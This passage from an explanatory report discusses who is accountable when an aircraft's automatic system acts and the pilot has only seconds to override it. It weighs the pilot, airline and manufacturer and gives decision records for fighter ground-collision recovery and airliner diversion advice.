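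The NASA and ASTM papers agree closely, but Andrew Lacher and Anna Dietrich contributed to both, so the papers do not independently support each other. Both papers describe how accountability should work under future rules rather than how a court would treat an accident today.

### Authority in name but no time to use it

Liability, unlike accountability, is a legal duty to pay for injury or damage. Lacher and colleagues leave it to US civil courts, and Blanks and colleagues exclude it from their paper. Each side could still use the arguments about accountability after an accident in which the pilot had an override but only two seconds to use it.

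**The case against the pilot** starts from the rule that the pilot in command remains accountable for actions taken during a flight. The pilot accepted the aircraft, knew that the function was active and had a switch that would have stopped it. Because the rule is clear, everyone knows beforehand who is in charge. But Lacher and colleagues want to hold a person accountable at the point where that person could have affected the outcome, and Inagaki and Sheridan likewise doubt that it is wise to blame someone who had too little time. A pilot who needed five seconds to respond but had less could not have used the switch in time.

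**The case for holding the airline responsible** is that it chose the function, set it up, maintained its sensors and trained the crew. It also profits from the flight and can spread the cost of an accident over many flights. This argument is persuasive when a repair was faulty or the training omitted the function, but much weaker when the fault lay in software the airline could neither inspect nor change.

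**The case against the manufacturer** is that its engineers decided when the system would intervene, and therefore how much time the pilot would have. Only they could have allowed more time or removed the need for a correction. The manufacturer could reply that it had disclosed the limit and the regulator had approved it. Heavier liability might also lead it to offer only a warning, so that the pilot's failure to respond became the obvious cause of any crash. Passengers would be worse off if automatic action would have prevented more accidents than a warning.

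The strongest position bases responsibility on how much time the pilot had to act. A pilot who could not have stopped a false pull-up within two seconds should not be held responsible for failing to stop it, but may still be responsible for ignoring a sensor warning ten minutes earlier, when there was time to switch the function off. This approach requires records of what the crew saw and when. It also gives manufacturers a reason to measure response times honestly, because an optimistic figure in the safety assessment could later count against them.

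### Two completed decision records

A decision record sets out the choice, the reasons for it and the evidence that would justify reopening it. The records below use times from the cases described earlier. The conditions for reopening a decision are examples, and a military authority would set its own limits for the fighter.

| Entry | Ground recovery on a fighter | Choosing a diversion airport on an airliner |
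|---|---|---|
| Danger | The pilot is unconscious, disoriented or late to pull up | A passenger is seriously ill in cruise |
| Time available | About 1.5 seconds after most pilots would have acted | About 30 minutes |
| Time the human needs | 5 seconds if prepared; 28 seconds after a blackout | Several minutes to compare runways, weather and hospitals |
| Time-critical? | Yes | No, unless a fire or fuel shortage develops |
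| Decision | The system acts | The system recommends; the captain decides |
| If the human does not respond | The system completes the recovery | The aircraft continues on its existing route |
| Worst false action | A needless 5 g pull-up into another aircraft in formation | Recommending a runway that is too short |
| Class of that failure | Catastrophic | Catastrophic if the crew lands there unchecked |
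| Main protection | Intervention at the last safe moment; position checked against the terrain | Runway length, fuel and age of the data shown beside each option |
| Override | Paddle switch or a firm push on the stick | The captain chooses another airport |
| Evidence before use | Analysis of shared sensor faults; recoveries over varied terrain; formation and low-level flights without needless activations | Checks of the airport data; trials in which crews receive a plausible but wrong recommendation |
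| Monitoring | Activations, cancellations and hours flown with the system off | Recommendations accepted, rejected and later found wrong |
| Who answers | Manufacturer for the prediction and recovery; air force for maintenance and training; pilot for switching the system off | Captain for the choice; airline for data and procedures; manufacturer for the calculation |
| Reopen the decision if | Any needless activation occurs in formation, or pilots routinely switch the system off | Crews accept wrong recommendations in trials, or the time available falls below what they need |
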